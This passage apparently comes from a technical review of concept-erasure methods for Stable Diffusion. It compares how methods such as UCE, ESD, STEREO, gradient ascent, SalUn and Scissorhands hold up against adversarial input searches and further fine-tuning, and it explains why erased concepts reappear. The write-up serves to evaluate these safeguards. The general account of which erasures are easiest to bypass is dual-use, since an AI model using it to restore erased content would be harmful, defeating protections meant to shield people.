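| Erased Stable Diffusion, cross-attention only | 3.6% | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| Erased Stable Diffusion, U-Net | 1.0% | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 52.2% |

All six methods seem to work with ordinary prompts. The input search separates methods that mostly block the prompt, such as UCE, from those that make the concept itself less likely, such as gradient ascent. The second group also damaged unrelated concepts more. STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resisted the input search, but the erased concept reappeared in 21% of images in one test that gave the model visual context. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend testing an erasure in several ways.

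They did not test SalUn or Scissorhands, but the training losses suggest whether each method blocks the prompt or removes the concept. SalUn trains the model to treat one prompt like another and doesn't directly change its unprompted predictions, so it should mostly block the prompt. Its 48% average on objects fits this. Scissorhands also raises the loss on the forgotten images, which brings it closer to gradient ascent. Even so, the celebrities it erased came back after ordinary fine-tuning, so a loss designed to remove a concept doesn't guarantee that the concept stays erased.

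*Roots Beneath the Cut* (2026) reports that erased objects could largely be restored even in models that had weights deleted rather than retrained, including models with deleted weights chosen by SalUn's and Scissorhands' scores. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) also found that models edited with leading erasure methods could still generate high-quality images of the erased concepts.

A method that is weaker against new inputs can be stronger against further training. UCE did worst in the input search but best in Suriyakumar and colleagues' fine-tuning test. Of the two versions of Erased Stable Diffusion, the cross-attention version was easier to get around with new inputs, but its erasures lasted longer when Aladawi and colleagues trained the models further.

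A likely reason is that a cross-attention edit changes how the model responds to particular words. Training on unrelated prompts seldom uses those words, so the edit survives, but an input that avoids them can still produce the concept. Changes elsewhere in the U-Net interfere more with how the model draws, which makes them harder to bypass, but almost any training on images can undo them. SalUn's default mask lets training change about 430 million weights, while the key and value matrices in cross-attention contain only about 19 million, so nearly all of SalUn's changes can fall outside the layers where erasures have lasted longest.
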